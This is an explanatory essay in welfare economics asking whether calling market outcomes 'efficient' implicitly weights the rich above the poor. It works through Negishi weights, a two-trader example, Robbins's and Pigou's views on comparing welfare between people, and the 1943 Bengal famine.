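# Whether judgments of market efficiency count the welfare of the rich for more than that of the poor

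## What the charge says and what economists mean by "efficient"

Welfare economics is the branch of economics that judges whether markets and policies make people better off. Its critics charge that when economists call an outcome "efficient", they count a rich person's welfare for more than a poor person's, because they measure each person's gain by what that person would pay for it. Suppose a new road saves one rich household time that it would pay $1,000 for, but takes away the peace and quiet of nine poor households, each of which would accept $100 for the loss. The gains exceed the losses by $100, so the road is efficient in a very common sense of the word, whether or not anyone compensates the poor households. Many economists would add that in calculating this they make no judgment about who should have what.

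The economist Brad DeLong put figures on the charge in *A Non-Sokratic Dialogue on Social Welfare Functions* (2003), an imagined conversation between two professors, Agathon and Glaukon. Agathon calculates that if the good an extra dollar does a person falls with the square of lifetime wealth, the market in effect gives Richard Cheney, then the American vice-president, about 400 times Glaukon's weight, and Bill Gates about 400 million times. Gates gets 16 trillion times the weight of an average Bengali peasant. Glaukon protests that economists are value neutral and care about efficiency, and Agathon replies that not caring about distribution is already a view about it.

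### Utility, money and whose gains count

In most of modern economics, utility means the degree to which a person gets what she prefers. Welfare means how well her life goes. Hammitt (2026) notes in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that economists commonly treat the two as the same by definition. Other accounts tie welfare to happiness, or to goods such as knowledge that are worth having whether or not one wants them. The difference between utility and welfare matters a great deal for an addict, but less for a charge about rich and poor, which needs only the premise that one more dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

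The marginal utility of money is the good that one more dollar does. Economists usually assume that it falls as income rises, and they measure how fast with an elasticity, ε, which is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by one percent. If ε is 1, a dollar does a tenth as much good for someone ten times as rich, and if ε is 2, it does a hundredth as much. Agathon assumes that ε is 2. If it were 1, his 400 would fall to 20 and his 16 trillion to 4 million, so much of what makes his figures shocking comes from the value he assumes for ε.

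Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up in money for something, and willingness to accept is the least she would take to part with it. Wealth limits what people can pay, obviously, but it also affects what they offer well short of that limit. For a small benefit,

*willingness to pay = gain in utility ÷ marginal utility of money.*

Two people who would enjoy a quiet street equally will therefore offer different amounts for it if a dollar matters more to one of them. If a dollar matters ten times as much to the poorer person, he will offer a tenth as much for the same enjoyment.

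A social welfare function ranks situations by combining everyone's utility into one figure. In an example from Adler (2013), *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*, Jim, Sue and Laura have utilities of 10, 30 and 40 in outcome x, and 11, 25 and 40 in outcome y. A utilitarian adds the utilities and picks x, because it totals 80 and y totals 76. Someone who puts the worst-off first picks y, because Jim is better off there. One can also multiply each person's utility by a number, called a welfare weight, before adding. If Jim's weight is more than five times Sue's, y has the higher total.

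Before adding up gains and losses, someone has to decide who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses count. If foreigners or people not yet born lack standing, a welfare function with equal weights still leaves them out, and so does a sum of dollars.

### Three senses of "efficient"

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The road is not a Pareto improvement, because nine households lose. A situation is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. A policy may also be called efficient if it yields the largest sum of willingness to pay, after subtracting what the losers would need to be paid to accept it. Cost-benefit analysts compute this dollar sum, and the road is efficient by this standard. The sum is closely related to the compensation test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain,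 whether or not they do.

The different senses of "efficient" are easy to confuse. Suppose two people have 100 loaves to live on, but ten go mouldy in a damp cupboard, leaving 45 each. That is inefficient, because both could eat more if the cupboard were dry. A division in which one person has 99 loaves and the other has 1 is Pareto efficient, because the second person can't have more without taking from the first. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, gives the example of a dictator who consumes everything beyond what keeps a group of slaves alive, which can also be Pareto efficient. But moving from 45 each to 99 and 1 is not a Pareto improvement, because one person loses 44 loaves, so Pareto's standard does not recommend it.

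The senses also differ in whether they commit an economist to a view on whose welfare counts for more. A Pareto improvement raises every weighted sum of utilities with positive weights, so an economist can approve of one without taking a side. The charge applies most strongly to the dollar sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes compensation tests as typically "biased in favor of the rich", who can offer a lot for whatever they want and who keep both the thing and the money if they never actually pay the losers.

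### What the two welfare theorems establish

The best-known results in favour of markets concern Pareto efficiency, not the dollar sum. According to the first welfare theorem, the outcome of a competitive market is Pareto efficient if there is a market for everything people care about, everybody takes prices as given, and people always want at least a little more of something. A factory that isn't charged for the smoke it sends over a neighbour's garden violates the first condition, and a monopolist violates the second. Still, the conditions are weak by the standards of economic theory, and Hammond considers this the theorem's great strength.

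Under the second welfare theorem, a competitive market can reach any Pareto efficient outcome, however equal or unequal, if wealth is first redistributed in the right way. The redistribution must use lump sums, which are payments that nobody can change by behaving differently. The theorem also requires more assumptions than the first. People must like mixtures of goods at least as well as extremes, production must show no economies of scale, and, in Hammond's version, wealth must not be concentrated in so small a group that its members could gain nothing even from free use of everyone else's resources. Even then, a market may have several equilibria for the same distribution of wealth, and it may settle at a worse one.

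Neither theorem identifies a best outcome among the efficient ones. With two people, the efficient outcomes usually form a curve, from nearly everything for one to nearly everything for the other. Which outcome a market reaches depends on who owned what at the start, and Hammond observes that markets by themselves cannot undo an injustice in that starting point. An economist who cites the first theorem to show that a market outcome is the best one is relying on a further premise.

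### Pigou, Robbins and comparisons between persons

An older generation of economists could choose among efficient outcomes by comparing what people gained and lost. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou argued that a transfer from a relatively rich man to a relatively poor man "of similar temperament" satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones, and so must raise total satisfaction. The argument also requires that the transfer not shrink national income. Pigou considered the objection that rich people's upbringing lets them get more out of a given income than poor people would. He conceded that poor people might spend a sudden rise in income foolishly for a while, but thought that their capacity to enjoy it would catch up with time, education and a new generation. He also thought that much of what the rich enjoy is being richer than others, which they keep if all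 the rich lose income together.

In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins pointed out that the law of diminishing marginal utility describes how a single person ranks alternatives. The more she has of a thing, the less she values another unit, but this implies nothing about how her satisfaction compares with anyone else's. If two economists disagree about which of two goods A prefers at given prices, they can ask A or watch what A buys. If they disagree about how A's satisfaction from £1,000 compares with B's from £2,000, asking them does not settle it, since neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. His hosts could call the claim hateful but could not refute it. Robbins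 concluded that such comparisons are value judgments with "no place in pure science".

Less famously, Robbins made the same point about markets a couple of pages later. An economist who shows that an equilibrium satisfies demand more fully than any alternative has not shown that it is desirable: "Equilibrium is just equilibrium." Robbins was willing for economists to compare people, but asked them to recognise equal capacity for satisfaction as an ethical assumption that they bring in from outside economics. In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". In passages quoted in Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, he described his own politics as provisional utilitarianism and held that political calculations which do not treat people as equals are in most cases "morally revolting".

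In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, Pigou (1951) still defended comparing the welfare of different people. He argued that nobody can prove that other people exist, yet everybody is sure of it, so the burden of proof lies on whoever denies that people are much alike. He added that economists need to compare only representative members of large groups, such as the citizens of Birmingham and Leeds, not particular individuals. Without even those group comparisons, he warned, economists could draw no conclusion about transfers between richer and poorer people.

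Pigou seems to be right for practical purposes, because a tax or a road affects thousands of people and averages are good enough. Robbins's view of the assumption's standing has held up well. Hammitt, writing almost a century later, still finds no objective method for comparing satisfactions, and thinks the problem arises even earlier than Robbins supposed. One person's choices reveal the order of her preferences but not their strength, so nobody can infer falling marginal utility from her behaviour without a further assumption. Many economists estimate ε from the way people avoid risk, and Hammitt calls the inference logically flawed. Adler and the philosopher John Broome defend a version of it that requires an extra axiom, namely that people are neutral toward risks to welfare itself.

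In the 1930s the dispute led economists to look for ways to judge policies without comparing one person's welfare with another's. Pareto improvements, which hurt nobody, can be judged this way, but almost every policy hurts somebody. John Hicks feared that so much caution would lead to "the euthanasia of our science" (quoted in Waldmann 2014, *Welfare Economics*). In 1939 Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor each proposed a compensation test, and cost-benefit analysts later arrived at much the same test by adding up gains and losses in dollars.

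### Weights on welfare and weights on dollars

Discussions of the charge often go wrong over the word "weight". A welfare weight multiplies a person's utility. A distributional weight multiplies a person's dollars. For small changes the two stand in a fixed relation,

*distributional weight = welfare weight × marginal utility of money,*

so equal weights of one kind generally mean unequal weights of the other. Take one rich and one poor person, and suppose that a dollar does ten times as much for the poor one.

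| What the analyst does | Weights on dollars, rich : poor | Weights on welfare, rich : poor |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the dollars as they stand | 1 : 1 | 10 : 1 |
| Counts everyone's welfare equally | 1 : 10 | 1 : 1 |
| Counts the poor person's welfare double | 1 : 20 | 1 : 2 |

An analyst who multiplies poor people's dollars by ten may thus be giving everyone's welfare equal weight, in which case "weighting in favour of the poor" describes only how the dollars are counted. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, distinguish utility-weights, which correct for the way willingness to pay understates what poor people gain, from equity-weights, which express a further judgment that gains to the poor matter more morally.

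The 10:1 ratio in the top row is an example of what economists call Negishi weights. Each person's welfare is weighted by the inverse of their marginal utility of money. Under these weights, a competitive market's outcome is the best one. Takashi Negishi published this result in 1960, and DeLong derives it in a few lines in *The Market's Social Welfare Function* (2003).

The critics face a difficulty too. The right-hand column makes sense only if somebody has compared what a dollar does for two different people, a comparison Robbins excluded from science. An economist who refuses all such comparisons can answer that the 10 is meaningless and that no hidden weights exist, but can then no longer present the $100 surplus from the road as an increase in total welfare.

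### Three readings of the charge

Some people who make the charge claim that the word "efficient" means, at least in part, that the welfare of the rich counts for more. If they are right, anyone who says "this is efficient, and everyone's welfare counts the same" contradicts herself. We can test this claim against definitions of the word and what the people who use it take themselves to be asserting.

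A claim about ranking is different because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The critic claims that efficiency ranks the options in exactly the same order as a sum of utilities weighted toward the rich. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers, for example, rank days by temperature in the same order, whatever their makers intended. The two rankings must match across all the options, so a match only for small changes, or only at the outcome a market happens to reach, is not enough. Pareto's standard doesn't fully match a weighted sum because it leaves many pairs of options unranked, while a weighted sum ranks every pair.

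The charge may also be about action. On this reading, anyone who builds the road without compensating the nine households has accepted a weighting toward the rich, whatever she says about it. Whether that is true depends on what else is done and why she builds the road. The tax system might make up the households' loss, or she might have reasons that don't rest on sums of welfare, such as respect for property or for freely made bargains.

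Agathon conflates two of these readings. His ratios concern ranking, but his retort to Glaukon concerns what an economist accepts by claiming not to care about distribution. Glaukon could grant all the ratios and still dispute the retort.

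## A market with one rich and one poor trader

Agathon's ratios rest on Negishi's theorem, and two people are enough to show how it works. Suppose Ruth and Paul own everything there is to consume, namely 100 loaves of bread and 100 litres of oil. Ruth starts with 85 loaves and 95 litres, and Paul with 15 loaves and 5 litres. They have the same tastes, and for each of them

*utility = log(loaves) + log(litres).*

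An extra loaf then adds less to a person's utility the more loaves he has. People with this utility function spend half their wealth on each good, whatever the prices. Since there is as much oil as bread, supply matches demand when both cost the same, say $1 a loaf and $1 a litre. At those prices Ruth's holdings are worth $180 and Paul's $20, so Ruth has 90 percent of the wealth. Paul sells five loaves, buys five litres and ends up with 10 of each, while Ruth ends up with 90 of each. (Two real people would haggle over the price, but one can imagine a thousand Ruths and a thousand Pauls, none of whom can move it.)

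The trade is a Pareto improvement. If the two utility scales are comparable, Paul gains far more than Ruth, because his utility rises by 0.29 and hers by 0.003. No further trade would help both of them, so the outcome is Pareto efficient.

An equal split is also Pareto efficient, and so is a split that gives Paul 90 of each. Someone who added up the two utilities would choose the equal split, because an extra loaf adds more to the utility of whoever has fewer. At the market outcome, an extra loaf would add nine times as much to Paul's utility as to Ruth's. Anyone who judges by a weighted sum of these utilities and thinks the market outcome is best must therefore give Ruth's utility nine times the weight of Paul's.

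### Where the weights come from

The short derivation by DeLong shows that the nine is no accident of the example. Suppose that some weighted sum of utilities is at its highest at the market outcome, and ask what its weights must be. Move a crumb of bread from Ruth to Paul. The sum falls by Ruth's weight times the utility she loses, and rises by Paul's weight times the utility he gains. The fall and the rise must be equal, because otherwise a small transfer in one direction or the other would raise the sum. Therefore

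*Ruth's weight × Ruth's marginal utility of bread = Paul's weight × Paul's marginal utility of bread.*

Next consider how each of them shops. If Ruth's last dollar did more for her when she spent it on oil than on bread, she would buy more oil and less bread. Once she has spent her money as well as she can, the last dollar does equally well on either good, and the utility it brings is her marginal utility of money. So for her, and likewise for Paul,

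*marginal utility of bread = price of bread × marginal utility of money.*

Ruth and Paul pay the same price for bread, so the price drops out when one combines the two equations:

*Ruth's weight ÷ Paul's weight = Paul's marginal utility of money ÷ Ruth's marginal utility of money.*

In the example one more dollar adds 1/90 to Ruth's utility and 1/10 to Paul's, which again yields weights of 9 to 1.

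DeLong assumes a market without externalities or market power, in which everyone consumes some of every good. The result also requires that marginal utility not rise with consumption, because the first equation holds wherever small transfers leave the sum unchanged, which is true at a minimum as well as a maximum. If one measured utility by multiplying loaves by litres, which ranks every bundle exactly as before, an extra dollar would add more to Ruth's utility than to Paul's, and the formula would give Ruth a weight of 1 and Paul a weight of 9. But the weighted sum would be 9,000 at the market outcome and 90,000 if Paul had everything. *Yquilibrium* (2023) contains a similar case, in which maximising a weighted sum of utilities fails to find the efficient outcomes.

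Negishi, in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, avoided this trouble by choosing, among the utility functions that fit a person's preferences, one whose marginal utility does not rise. He wanted to prove that a competitive equilibrium exists, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu had already done in another way. He starts with arbitrary weights on people's utilities, finds the division of goods that maximises the weighted sum, and works out the prices that go with it. At those prices, a person's share may cost more or less than the value of what she owns. Negishi raises the weight of anyone with money left over and lowers the weight of anyone who has overspent. He then proves that for some set of weights each person's share costs exactly the value of what she owns, which makes the division a market equilibrium.

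With equal weights, Ruth and Paul would each get goods worth $100. Ruth would have $80 left over and Paul would be $80 short, so Ruth's weight has to rise relative to Paul's until the ratio is 9 to 1. The procedure fits the weights to whatever distribution of wealth exists. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, point out that Negishi used the weights as a mathematical tool, and that many later economists have used the technique without making any claim about what is good.

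### Weighting by wealth is a special case

Ruth has nine times Paul's wealth, and her utility gets nine times the weight of his. In a 2016 post on the website of the research centre Equitable Growth, DeLong stated the general rule: if utility is logarithmic in lifetime wealth, Negishi's weights multiply each person's utility by that person's wealth. The rule still holds when tastes differ in some ways. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) restates a classical result by Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale about people whose preferences fit a utility function that doubles when they have twice as much of everything. For them, the market outcome maximises the sum of each person's budget times the logarithm of their utility. If Ruth cared mostly for oil and Paul mostly for bread, they would end up with different mixtures, but with budgets of $180 and $20 the weights on these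 logarithms would still be 9 to 1.

The rule no longer holds if ε changes. If a basket is one loaf and one litre, Ruth ends up with 90 baskets and Paul with 10. Their preferences between bread and oil don't determine how fast the value of each additional basket falls, and the weights depend heavily on that rate.

| ε | Utility from *b* baskets | Weights on welfare, Ruth : Paul |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *b* | 1 : 1 |
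| 0.5 | 2√*b* | 3 : 1 |
| 1 | log *b* | 9 : 1 |
| 1.26 | −1/*b*^0.26 | about 16 : 1 |
| 2 | −1/*b* | 81 : 1 |

The ratio is 9 to the power ε. The prices, the trade and the final holdings are the same in every row. Agathon used the last row. Richard Layard and colleagues estimated the value of 1.26 from surveys of happiness in 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Nyborg's *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-Making* cites their figure as evidence that money matters more to poor households, but adds that economists have no generally accepted way to measure this. Climate economists apply the same kind of weights to whole regions. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) notes that the weights are always higher for the wealthy when people have identical utility functions and falling marginal utility.

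### Adding up dollars

An analyst who adds up small gains and losses in dollars uses these weights, even if she has never heard of Negishi. A person's willingness to pay for a small benefit is the gain in utility divided by their marginal utility of money, so the dollar total multiplies each unit of their utility by 1 over their marginal utility of money. These are Negishi's weights, as Nyborg shows. Suppose the town can afford one street lamp, which would add 0.01 to Ruth's utility if placed on her street or 0.01 to Paul's if placed on his. Ruth would pay 90 cents for it and Paul 10 cents, so the analyst would give it to Ruth. She would do the same even if the lamp did Paul eight times as much good, because he would then pay only 80 cents.

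Nyborg imagines a government choosing between two routes for a power line, each through a recreation area. The areas have equally many users with the same preferences, and the line would cause the same damage and loss of utility in both. The users of area A are richer, but the government doesn't know this. A sound valuation study shows that people would pay more to protect A, so the government puts the line through B. When it later needs a site for a hazardous waste dump, the same method leads it to choose B again. Nobody wants to favour rich people, and the project has nothing to do with redistribution. The bias is in the unit of measurement, so one can't expect it to average out over many projects.

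Analysts call such a sum "unweighted". Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights*, object that the word suggests there are no weights, when in fact every dollar gets equal weight. They also prove that, for a wide family of social welfare functions, equal weights on dollars agree with the function at every possible distribution of money only if the function ranks all those distributions as equally good. The first row of the table is such a case, where ε is 0 and the total is 100 baskets' worth of utility however Ruth and Paul divide the baskets. An economist can therefore add up dollars and count everyone's welfare equally if she thinks, as few economists do, that a dollar does as much for Ruth as for Paul.

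The match between dollars and Negishi's weights holds only for small changes. For large ones, Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that total willingness to pay can favor both a change and its reversal. In their example, Ann and Bob have the same preferences over income and length of life, and they swap situations. Suppose Ann has $20,000 a year and 50 years to live, Bob has $100,000 a year and 40 years, and both judge a life by multiplying the two numbers. Ann would pay $75,000 a year for the swap, because $25,000 for 40 years is as good to her as what she has. Bob would need $60,000 a year to accept it, because $80,000 for 50 years is as good to him as what he has. Ann would pay $15,000 a year more than Bob needs, so the total favors the swap. After the swap their positions are reversed, so the total favors swapping back by the same amount.

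For large changes, the dollar sum can rank each of two situations above the other. A sum of utilities with fixed weights can't do this, so the dollar sum doesn't follow any such sum, whether or not the weights favour the rich. Critics who describe cost-benefit analysis as a welfare function biased toward the rich may therefore understate the problem, because it need not rank large changes consistently.

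### Any efficient outcome has weights

The weights are not evidence of what anybody wanted. Suppose a clerk draws a number from a hat, gives Ruth that percentage of both goods, and gives the other trader the rest. If the number is 73, the result is Pareto efficient, and with logarithmic utility it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with weights of 73 for Ruth and 27 for the other trader, even though the clerk had no view about Ruth's importance. Argenziano and Gilboa prove more generally that, in an economy with falling marginal utility where everyone has some of every good, an outcome is efficient exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of utilities with positive weights.

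They then shrink the economy to a single good, money. With nothing to trade and no prices, everybody keeps what they have. That outcome still maximises a weighted sum in which the richer person counts for more. The inequality existed before any market opened. They conclude that the implicit complaint is that markets leave inequality in place, since free trade only improves on what people already own.

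The market outcome's unequal weights don't show that whoever calls it efficient values people unequally. Every efficient outcome in the example has weights, and all but one have unequal weights, so calling an outcome efficient can't commit anyone to a particular set. But an economist who prefers the market outcome to every other efficient one needs a reason for her choice. She might value Ruth's welfare at nine times Paul's, or she might think that people should keep what they own.

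*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that some efficient outcomes don't maximise any weighted sum of people's welfare in which everyone has a positive weight. Allowing zero weights creates another problem. If one person has a weight of 1 and another has 0, the sum is the same whether the second person gets what the first can't use or it goes to waste, but wasting it is inefficient. The paper solves this by maximising in rounds. The first round may ignore some people, and later rounds choose among the tied outcomes until everyone has counted. These cases lie at the limit where someone's weight shrinks to zero, and people who own too little to survive can be close to that limit.

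A social welfare function also has to rank situations other than the one the market reached, and when circumstances change, the market no longer matches the choices of someone who cares nine times as much about Ruth as about Paul. Suppose Ruth discovers another 100 litres of oil on her land. The price of oil falls to 50 cents, her share of total wealth rises to 91.25 percent, and the weights that fit the market outcome become about 10.4 to 1. Paul now gets 8.75 loaves and 17.5 litres, which he prefers to what he had, but someone whose weights were 9 to 1 would have given him 10 loaves and 20 litres.

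Or suppose that, before the discovery, somebody takes $10 from Ruth and gives it to Paul, so that they end up with 85 and 15 of each good. Pareto's standard doesn't rank this change, because Ruth loses. The dollar sum stays the same, because Ruth would pay $10 to prevent the transfer and Paul would pay $10 to get it. A sum of their welfare with weights fixed at 9 to 1 falls, because nine times Ruth's loss of welfare is more than Paul's gain. The claim that efficiency ranks options as a weighted sum does is therefore correct only for small changes around a given outcome, and only if efficiency is measured in dollars.

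A defender can add that the dollar rule does not favour Ruth in particular, since Paul would have the weight of nine if they exchanged fortunes. This answers anyone who suspects the rule of favouring particular people, but it does not answer the charge that whoever is rich counts for more.

### Rescaling the utilities

The example so far assumes that a unit of utility means the same for both traders, but nothing they do in the market shows this. If we divide all of Paul's utility numbers by nine, he ranks every bundle as before and buys the same things, but an extra dollar now adds 1/90 to his utility, just as it does to Ruth's. The weights become 1 to 1. Dividing by 900 instead would make them 1 to 100, in Paul's favour. Negishi's proof works on any of these scales because it requires only a utility function for each person that fits their choices and has no rising marginal utility, and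 there are infinitely many such functions.

DeLong wrote in his summary of the theorem for Equitable Growth that the greatest weight goes to the desires of "those who have the least need for goods and services". That claim compares different people's needs, and the theorem provides no such comparison. Nyborg likens the marginal utility of money to an exchange rate. A Norwegian comparing two computers in Norwegian shops doesn't need to know the rate between kroner and dollars, but she does if one of the computers is in New York. Similarly, Ruth's willingness to pay is enough to rank projects by how much they help her, but comparing her gain with Paul's loss requires knowing what a dollar is worth to each of them on a common scale.

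The charge therefore needs a premise that the mathematics can't provide. Someone who rejects all comparisons between persons escapes the 9 to 1 but, as with the road, can no longer speak of total welfare. They can say only that Ruth and Paul have made every trade that would help both. Someone who accepts comparisons and still wants the market outcome to maximise an equally weighted total has to explain the factor of nine in another way, for example by holding that Ruth feels everything nine times as strongly as Paul does. This is close to what Robbins's visitor believed about his caste. The view is possible, but I doubt that many defenders of markets would want to hold it, and they would need evidence for it beyond Ruth's wealth.

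### Counting what people notice

Argenziano and Gilboa think that ordinary choices do contain the missing information. In their example, two economics professors want the only reserved parking space. Frank uses a wheelchair, and Ted can walk. Ted agrees that Frank should have the space, but then wonders why they are both about to teach students that comparisons of welfare between people have no scientific basis.

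Their solution starts from the limits of perception. In 1834 Ernst Weber found that the smallest increase in a weight that people notice is roughly a fixed proportion of the original weight. Psychologists call the smallest change that a person detects reliably, usually 75 percent of the time, a just noticeable difference. In 1956 Duncan Luce brought the idea into the theory of choice. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but enough grains turn a cup someone likes into one she can't drink. A utility function that fits such behaviour has to put the right number of noticeable steps between any two options, so an economist can no longer stretch it at will. Comparing people's welfare also requires treating one person's step as equal to another's, as Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable."

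Suppose Ruth and Paul each notice a change of 5 percent in how much bread they have. Paul, with 10 loaves, notices a change of half a loaf, while Ruth, with 90, notices only changes of at least four and a half loaves. If they moved to 50 loaves each, Paul would gain about 33 noticeable steps and Ruth would lose about 12. Counting every step equally favours the move, and Argenziano and Gilboa call this "one person one vote". Multiplying Ruth's steps by nine raises her loss to about 108 and favours the market outcome, which they call "one dollar one vote". Perception that follows Weber's law gives exactly the logarithmic utility used in the example. The weights therefore equal people's wealth, provided people are equally sensitive to at least one good, such as calories or sleep.

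A later paper by Argenziano and Gilboa, *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), supports Edgeworth's proposal with an axiom. If two situations differ only in what one person has, society should prefer one of them exactly when that person noticeably prefers it. Together with some technical assumptions, this axiom implies that society adds up noticeable steps and counts everyone's steps equally. Yew-Kwang Ng had derived a similar result in 1975 from the principle that society should prefer an option if at least half of its members noticeably prefer it and nobody noticeably prefers the opposite. Argenziano and Gilboa find that principle harder to accept because it implies that a society of two should prefer to take a cent from the person who can't notice the loss and give it to the one who can notice the gain.

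Argenziano and Gilboa discuss an awkward consequence of their method. A wine connoisseur notices many differences between a fine bottle and a poor one, and a novice hardly any, so by this method the connoisseur should get the fine bottle, even though she may have acquired her palate by being able to afford good wine. Pigou faced the same difficulty with rich people's upbringing, and Argenziano and Gilboa answer much as he did, by considering longer-term effects. If the novice's taste would improve with practice, giving him some of the good wine now may produce a greater number of noticeable steps over both their lives.

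A more basic worry is that a noticeable step may be the wrong unit. A decorator may notice tiny differences between shades of white without caring much about them, while a person in pain may care a great deal about each step of relief. Weber worked with physical stimuli, and Argenziano and Gilboa extend his law to consumption "for the sake of the argument". Experiments could show how many steps lie between Paul's 10 loaves and 50, but not that one of his steps matters as much as one of Ruth's. The axiom assumes this by requiring society to be exactly as sensitive to each person as that person is. Fleurbaey and Hammitt hold that no measure of well-being is neutral when used to compare people, and that seems true of this one. The measure does make the premise easier to inspect, though. If one noticeable step counts the same for everybody and Weber's law holds for bread and oil, Ruth and Paul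 can be compared on a common scale, and the weights on that scale that fit the market outcome are 9 to 1.

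## The Bengal famine and what Pareto efficiency leaves out

In the market with Ruth, Paul ends up poor but can live on what he has. The 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India, and the epidemics that followed killed between 1.5 and 3 million people, some of whom died outside well-stocked food shops. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people starved because their wages no longer bought enough rice, even though Bengal still had a good deal of it. By his figures, the rice supply in 1943 was about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years but 13 percent above that of 1941, when there was no famine.

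The price of rice in Calcutta nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943. Sen traces the rise first to the war, when the government paid for much of its military spending by printing money. The wartime boom raised incomes in Calcutta, and official schemes there supplied more than a million workers with cheap food. Farm labourers mostly missed the boom but still paid the higher prices. Around the town of Bolpur, a labourer's daily wage rose by 35 percent between December 1941 and May 1943 while rice rose more than fivefold, so a day's work bought about a quarter as much rice as before. Sharecroppers were often no richer than labourers in normal times, but they received their pay in rice and fared much better. In five villages in the district of Faridpur, the famine wiped out 40 percent of the families of farm labourers and 6 percent of those of peasants and sharecroppers.

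Sen uses "entitlements" to mean the things a person can legally obtain by using or trading what they own, including their labour. People starve if their entitlements don't include enough food. The term describes what the law allows and implies no approval. Sen wrote that starvation can reflect "legality with a vengeance". During the famine, people died outside shops that the state protected, and nobody had broken the law by refusing to feed them.

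Historians have disputed Sen's account of the supply. Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, argues that there was a real shortage, though nobody can establish its size. Sen thought that farmers and traders had held back large amounts of rice, hoping for higher prices. But when the government sent 2,850 officers to search 250,000 premises in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah in August 1943, they found only about a month's food for the city, including what the government and employers held. Prices also stayed fairly high after the good harvest at the end of the year, when hoarders would have been selling. One leading merchant estimated the shortage at a million tons, in a province that needed about nine million a year. Ó Gráda concludes that Britain could have made up the shortage in peacetime, and that the famine was "the product of wartime priorities".

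The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Sen (1985), in *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, accepts that a fall in food supply can be a major cause of a famine, but one still has to explain why some people lose their food and others don't. Ó Gráda's own figures support this, since the harvest fell most in western Bengal but nearly two-thirds of the additional deaths were in the east. Ó Gráda's argument about hoarding seems stronger, but on either account the people who died were mostly those with little to sell except their labour.

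Neither account makes Bengal a test of the first welfare theorem. Indian provinces had banned rice exports to one another. Officials removed boats and rice from the coast because the army feared a Japanese invasion, and in August 1943 the government imposed a maximum price, which drove much of the trade onto the black market. In June 1943, a maund of rice (about 82 pounds) cost about 30 rupees in one Bengali market, 18 in neighbouring Bihar and 6 in Sind, in the far west of India. In a single competitive market, merchants would have moved rice to Bengal until the price gaps were no larger than the cost of transport. A defender of markets can fairly say that this was not a free market, but that leaves open whether a free one would have fed everybody.

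### A competitive market in which people starve

The standard theory of competitive markets rules out starvation by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. Since nobody has to accept a trade that leaves them worse off, everyone also survives with trade. In *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* ("Walrasian" here means competitive), Coles and Hammond (1993) drop the assumption that everyone could survive without trading. They point out that few people anywhere could live for long on their own resources, and ask whether starvation must then result from some market failure such as monopoly.

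Their main example is an economy of farmers who differ only in how much land they own and care only about food. Half are landowners with 9.5 acres each, and the rest are labourers with half an acre each. Each acre needs a fixed amount of labour and yields one unit of grain. A person needs one unit to live and can farm up to 12 acres. There are only ten acres for every landowner, so the landowners can farm all the land themselves. Additional workers would add nothing to the harvest, so the wage falls to zero. A labourer can rent out his half acre for half a unit of grain, but he needs a whole unit, so he starves while each landowner has 9.5 units.

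This market has no failures such as monopoly or pollution, and everyone takes prices as given. Coles and Hammond prove that equilibria of this kind are Pareto efficient. In the example, this is because each landowner and labourer have ten units between them and eat all ten, so the labourer can have more only if the landowner has less.

The proof requires that a dying man still prefer more food to less. If half a unit did the labourer no good because he would die anyway, the market outcome would be inefficient, but the Pareto improvement would be to give his half unit to the landowner.

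With more land per person, the wage can settle at exactly what a landless worker needs to survive. Some of the landless then find work and live, while others just like them find none and die. Coles and Hammond count the zero-wage case as a full competitive equilibrium, but not this one, because those who die would rather have worked at the going wage.

Starvation is avoidable in both cases. Coles and Hammond show that equal shares of land would save everybody, and so would a tax on land rent if the government divided the proceeds equally. In the example a tax of 20 percent would raise two units from each landowner and labourer together, and give one back to each. The landowner would end up with 8.6 units and the labourer with 1.4. Subsidising food out of taxes on land and wages would save nobody, because prices would adjust until a labourer's income after tax bought exactly as much as before.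 (This last result depends on the fixed amount of labour per acre.)

### Silence and bias

In another possible outcome, the landowner has 9 units of grain and the labourer has 1, which is enough for the labourer to live. This outcome is Pareto efficient too. Pareto's standard does not rank it against the market outcome, because the landowner would lose half a unit of grain in moving to it and the labourer would die in moving back, so neither move is a Pareto improvement.

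Pareto efficiency leaves the two outcomes unranked, which is different from ranking the one in which the labourer starves higher. A weighted sum of welfare that was highest at that outcome would have to give his life almost no weight, since the weights that fit a market outcome are larger for the rich and smaller for the poor. But, as with Ruth and Paul, calling the outcome Pareto efficient doesn't commit anyone to such a sum, because the outcome in which he lives is efficient too. The charge of favouring the rich therefore fails here, both as a claim about what "Pareto efficient" means and as a claim about how it ranks outcomes. One can still object that a standard that can't rank these two outcomes is not much use in a famine.

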